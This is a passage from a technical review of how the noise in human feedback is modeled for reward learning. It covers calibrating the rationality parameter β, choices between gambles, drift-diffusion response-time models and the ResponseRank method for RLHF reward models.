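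They studied three kinds of feedback and modeled each as a Boltzmann-rational choice from a different set of options. In a demonstration, the person steers the robot and chooses among all the available actions at every step. In a comparison, the person chooses between two trajectories. In an emergency stop, the person watches the robot and chooses when to halt it.

For each kind of feedback, they estimated β from 20 answers, five for each of four known reward functions. The learner then had to infer an unknown reward function from only five answers. When the simulated people were very unreliable, the robot chose much better with the fitted β than when it assumed β = 1, and about as well as with the true value.

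A wrong β normally just rescales the utilities, but this learner couldn't rescale them freely. It averaged 1,000 fixed reward functions, weighted by their probability, so β determined how strongly each answer shifted those probabilities. Suppose a learner has only two hypotheses: X is one point better than Y, or Y is one point better than X. It favors the first by 10 to 1, and then the person picks Y. This answer divides those odds by exp(β). The odds fall to about 6 to 1 if the learner assumes that β is 0.5, but they become 2,200 to 1 in favor of the second hypothesis if it assumes that β is 10. A person whose true β is 0.5 would pick Y 38% of the time even if X were one point better.

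Overestimating β was much more harmful than underestimating it in these experiments. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side when no good estimate is available, and they support this advice with three propositions.

- If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes.
- A higher assumed β makes the learner more confident.
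- If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β increases.

The first proposition is wrong as stated. If an error-free teacher picks the apple over the banana, a gap of 6 makes that choice more probable than a gap of 1 does under any positive β, even if the true gap is 1. The proof shows that the chosen option is the best one under the true reward function, but not that the true reward function gives this choice the highest probability. The third proposition is true of an upper bound on the likelihood, but not always of the likelihood itself. When a person picks the worse of two options, the likelihood always falls as β rises, but with more options it can rise at first. If three options are worth 0, 9 and 10 and the person picks the one worth 9, the likelihood rises from 33% at β = 0 to 38% at β = 0.5 before it falls. The case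 for a low estimate therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

### Several kinds of feedback

Even if a learner can rescale its rewards freely, it needs the ratio between β values to combine several kinds of feedback. The same is true for a developer adding a helpfulness reward to a harmlessness reward. Suppose reaching a green square and avoiding a red one are both worth 1 point, but the learner infers the first from demonstrations with a β of 0.2 and the second from comparisons with a β of 2. If it assumes β = 1 for both, it will give up as many as ten green squares to avoid one red square.

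The values of β also affect which kind of feedback the learner should request. Ghosal and colleagues found that highly rational people provided the most information through demonstrations, but irrational people provided more through comparisons, even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback. A demonstration is a choice among many options, and an erratic person is likely to choose one that reveals little about the reward function. A comparison limits the person to two options, which the learner selected because the choice between them is informative.

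In one experiment, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons, and the learner needed the correct values mainly to choose its questions well. In another experiment, the default value was too high for every kind of feedback, and the correct values mattered more for interpreting the answers. So a low estimate is relatively safe with one kind of feedback, but it can lead a learner to ask the wrong questions when several kinds are available.

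Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped when people gave too little weight to later rewards or focused on the most intense moments of an experience. It didn't help when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. In that case the best-fitting β varied between reward functions, so a value estimated on one task didn't transfer to the next. Even where fitting β helped, a learner with an exact model of the bias often did much better.

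In a study of seven people where the controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery, calibration improved learning from demonstrations but not from comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. Calibration helped most when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The sample was small, and the method requires people to adopt someone else's reward function. Someone who carefully follows a simple rule about colored squares may be much less careful when judging essays. The paper acknowledges that calibrating people this way may be difficult in some settings.

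Ratings raise the same issue. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines pairwise comparisons with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with a separate noise parameter for each type of feedback. A person giving a thumbs-up implicitly compares the item with a threshold of acceptability, so the noise includes uncertainty about where that threshold lies.

### Choices between gambles

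A teacher who never makes mistakes can still reveal the ratios between utility gaps by choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble. Suppose the teacher can have a pear for certain, or a gamble with probability q of an apple and 1 − q of a banana. With utilities of 7 for the pear, 8 for the apple and 2 for the banana, the two options are equally good when

8q + 2(1 − q) = 7,

which gives q = 5/6. An error-free teacher takes the pear when q is below 83.3% and the gamble when it is above. This switching point shows that the pear's lead over the banana is five-sixths of the apple's.

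A noisy teacher picks the gamble exactly half the time at the same value of q. This holds for any β above zero and any increasing link function that equals one half when the utility gap is zero, so the learner doesn't have to know the noise model. The overall scale remains undetermined because, near the switching point, the log-odds of picking the gamble rise by 6β for each unit of q, which is again the product of β and a utility gap.

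Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study a related problem in which the learner watches someone make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. For example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have an infection. Let c be the cost of treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat an infected one. If the probability of infection is q, the expected cost is c(1 − q) with treatment and (1 − c)q without it, so the doctor should treat when q exceeds c. A doctor who starts treating at a 20% probability of infection considers a missed infection four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

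If every patient were obviously healthy or obviously infected, doctors with very different values of c would make identical decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that uncertainty makes preferences easier to identify, because the learner needs to see decisions about patients whose probability of infection is close to c. For a doctor who always decides optimally and whose patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 100 decisions would typically narrow c to a range of 0.02. The result also extends to some suboptimal decision-makers, such as a doctor who uses only some of the test results but makes the best use of them. These mistakes come from a limited decision rule rather than Boltzmann noise, so the method recovers the trade-off without estimating β.

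This assumes that people treat probabilities correctly. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) found that people tend to give too little weight to high probabilities. With the weighting curve they estimated for gains, the teacher above would switch to the gamble only when the chance of an apple reached about 97%. A learner that assumed the teacher treated probabilities correctly would conclude that the gap between the apple and the pear was about 3% of the gap between the apple and the banana, when it is 17%.

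Analysts can also combine gambles with a noise model. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Liu, 2026) estimates a person's utility function and the scale of their Gumbel errors together, using comparisons and prior information about the person's attitude to risk. Both have definite values only if the analyst fixes the unit of utility, for example by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best.

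### Response times

People tend to answer quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are close. The standard mathematical account of this is the drift-diffusion model, which *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses to train reward models. In this model, the teacher accumulates evidence about which option is better. The evidence starts at zero and fluctuates randomly while changing at an average rate r, the drift, which equals the utility gap. The teacher picks one option when the evidence reaches a boundary at +a and the other when it reaches −a.

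If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the probability of choosing the better option and the mean time to decide are

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar)) and E[T] = (a/r) tanh(ar).

The choice probability follows the logistic curve with β = 2a, so in this model a more rational teacher is one who waits for more evidence before answering.

The choice probability depends only on the product of a and r, but the mean decision time also depends on their ratio. A teacher with drift r = 1 and boundary a = 1 chooses the better option 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. A teacher with r = 0.5 and a = 2 is equally accurate but takes 3.05 units. The log-odds are 2 in both cases, so ar = 1. Dividing the average choice, scored as +1 or −1, by the mean time gives r/a, which is 1 for the first teacher and 0.25 for the second. Multiplying ar by r/a gives r², which is 1 and 0.25, so the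 utility gaps are 1 and 0.5.

Decision times could help settle whether a professor with larger log-odds is more cautious or cares more about the papers. Suppose her log-odds are 8 times those of a colleague. When two options are equally good, the mean time to decide is a², where a is the height of the decision boundary. If she is simply more cautious, her boundary is 8 times as high, so she takes 64 times as long as her colleague to decide a tie. If she is equally cautious but the papers matter 8 times as much to her, she takes the same time as her colleague on average.

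The scale of the noise is still a convention. If the noise has a standard deviation of s, the formulas become

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar/s²)) and E[T] = (a/r) tanh(ar/s²),

and multiplying a, r and s by the same number changes neither of them.

| Drift | Boundary | Noise (standard deviation) | Better option chosen | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 88% | 3.05 |
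| 2 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 |

Response times distinguish the first teacher from the second, but not from the third, whose utility gap is twice as large. With only one teacher, this ambiguity affects only the unit in which utility is measured. Comparing two teachers' utilities requires assuming that their evidence is equally noisy, which may be false if one of them knows more about the subject.

### Preferences without a noise distribution

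*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can reveal which option is better even if the learner knows nothing about the distribution of the noise. The model assumes that on each occasion the teacher perceives a gap v that varies randomly around the true gap Δ, and that the teacher answers faster when v is further from zero, though the learner doesn't need to know how much faster.

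The test uses deadlines. By any given time, the teacher has answered "apple" on the occasions when v was above some level z, and "banana" on those when v was below −z. If "apple" is ahead at every deadline, then P(v > z) is at least P(v < −z) for every positive z. The mean of v is

Δ = ∫₀^∞ [P(v > z) − P(v < −z)] dz,

so it can't be negative, and the apple is at least as good as the banana.

Choice rates alone can mislead when the noise is lopsided. Suppose a teacher sees X as 1 point better than Y 60% of the time, but the other 40% of the time notices a flaw that makes X look 3 points worse. The average gap is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so Y is better. A logistic fit would rank X first because the teacher chooses it more often. But the teacher chooses Y faster, so Y is ahead at early deadlines and X is ahead only at the end. The deadline test therefore reaches no conclusion, which avoids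 the logistic fit's error.

If the noise is symmetric, the learner can also use response times to rank the utility gaps, because the perceived gap is larger than the true gap exactly half the time. For each pair, the learner finds the time by which the answers choosing the preferred item amount to half of all answers, including those given later. A shorter time means a larger gap.

Response times can correct an error that a pooled fit makes. In an earlier example, the pooled fit ranked item B above item A, although A led a reference item by 3 points and B led it by only 1, because a much noisier teacher had judged A. If both teachers take 1/|v| seconds to answer when they perceive a gap of v, A has been chosen in half of its comparisons with the reference item after a third of a second, and B in half of its comparisons after one second. The learner can infer that A is better than B, although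 nobody compared them. The inference fails if one teacher is generally slower than the other.

The usual drift-diffusion model always passes the deadline test, because right and wrong answers about a pair have the same distribution of response times in that model. In practice, the learner needs many answers about each pair to estimate that distribution, but RLHF datasets often contain only one.

### Training reward models on response times

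Sawarni and colleagues train a model to predict the mean response time for each pair, so they don't need repeated answers. With choices scored as +1 or −1 and the boundary set to 1, the utility gap equals the average choice divided by the mean time. A simple method would therefore choose rewards that minimize (Y − r(X)t(X))², where Y is the recorded choice, r(X) is the predicted utility gap for pair X, and t(X) is the predicted mean time. A 10% error in the predicted time would then cause an error of about 10% in the gap.

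Their main method adds a correction:

(Y − [T − t(X)]ρ(X) − r(X)t(X))².

Here T is the recorded time and ρ(X) is a rough estimate of the gap made from choices alone. If the predicted time t(X) is too long, T − t(X) is negative on average and offsets the error. When t(X) and ρ(X) are both 10% too high, the estimated gap is off by only about 1%. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality.

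Response times help most when the gap is large, because teachers then rarely make the mistakes that an ordinary reward model uses to infer the gap's size. When the teacher answers, the evidence equals the drift multiplied by the response time, plus accumulated noise whose variance is the mean response time, E[T]. The variance of the estimated gap is therefore 1/E[T] per comparison. It grows roughly in proportion to the gap, while the variance of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially. The table applies these formulas to a single pair.

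| True gap | Better option chosen | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1, choices alone | Comparisons with response times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 240 | 130 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 10,000 | 300 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 550,000 | 500 |

If the boundary is unknown, choices determine the product ar and response times determine the ratio r/a. According to the paper, the scaled reward r/a is enough for standard learning from human feedback. Tests of this case used randomly generated neural networks as the true rewards and 11 boundaries between 0.5 and 2.5. Regret, the reward lost by picking the worse option, was 14% to 20% lower with response times than with choices alone. The simple method without the correction did almost as well on this measure.

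They also used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 image preferences, and again found lower errors and regret with the corrected method. But they generated both the choices and the response times from the drift-diffusion model, using an existing reward model's scores as the true utilities. The experiments therefore show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but provide no evidence that real annotators follow the drift-diffusion model.

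Reading time is a particular concern because the recorded time includes the time annotators spend reading both responses before they can compare them. Sawarni and colleagues argue that a small error in the assumed reading time has only a second-order effect. Their correction protects against errors in the predicted time t(X), but not against errors in the recorded time T. If every recorded time is 0.3 units too long, the predicted times are too, so the correction averages zero and the error remains. With a boundary of 1, the method would then estimate true gaps of 1 and 3 as about 0.72 and 1.58, making the larger gap look 2.2 times the smaller one instead of 3 times.

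### Ranking answers by speed

*ResponseRank* makes weaker assumptions about response times. It sorts each annotator's answers from fastest to slowest and treats faster answers as signs of larger utility gaps, without assuming how much larger. It never compares times between annotators, so it doesn't matter if some are slower overall than others.

It then trains the reward model to reproduce both the choices and the rankings. Suppose an annotator gives two answers, and the reward model predicts that the chosen responses are better by g₁ for the faster answer and g₂ for the slower one. The Plackett–Luce model gives this ranking a probability of

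exp(g₁) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1) × exp(g₂) / (exp(g₂) + 1).

The 1 in each denominator comes from a dummy entry with a gap of zero, which the method always places last. This entry pushes the predicted gaps to be positive, so that the reward model's predictions match the annotator's choices. With only one answer to rank, the formula becomes the ordinary logistic curve with β = 1.

Under reasonable conditions, a perfect ranking of all utility gaps would determine the utilities up to a positive affine transformation. The formula also returns a definite scale, but this scale reflects how much randomness the Plackett–Luce model assumes in the rankings and doesn't measure β.

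In simulations, *ResponseRank* matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61% to 83% as much data. The simulated annotators worked at different speeds. A method that tried to predict exact response times from utility gaps without accounting for these differences did worse than one that ignored response times.

On real data, however, ranking answers by response time did not produce a useful signal. The dataset, MultiPref, contains judgments of language model responses from 227 crowd workers, with four annotations for each comparison. The researchers suggest that the ranking may have failed because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge separate qualities and write justifications, all of which added to the recorded time.

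Two other measures of strength did better. Ranking answers by whether annotators called a preference "clear" or "slight" raised accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by a statistically insignificant 0.6 percentage points. Ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed raised it by 3.0 points and matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement is just another measure of the choice rate, so it can't distinguish a large utility gap from careful annotators.

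A fairer test of response times would use a dataset in which annotators only had to pick the better response. The dataset would record when they finished reading and when they answered, and would include some questions several times, so that researchers could check whether slow answers came from closely matched pairs.
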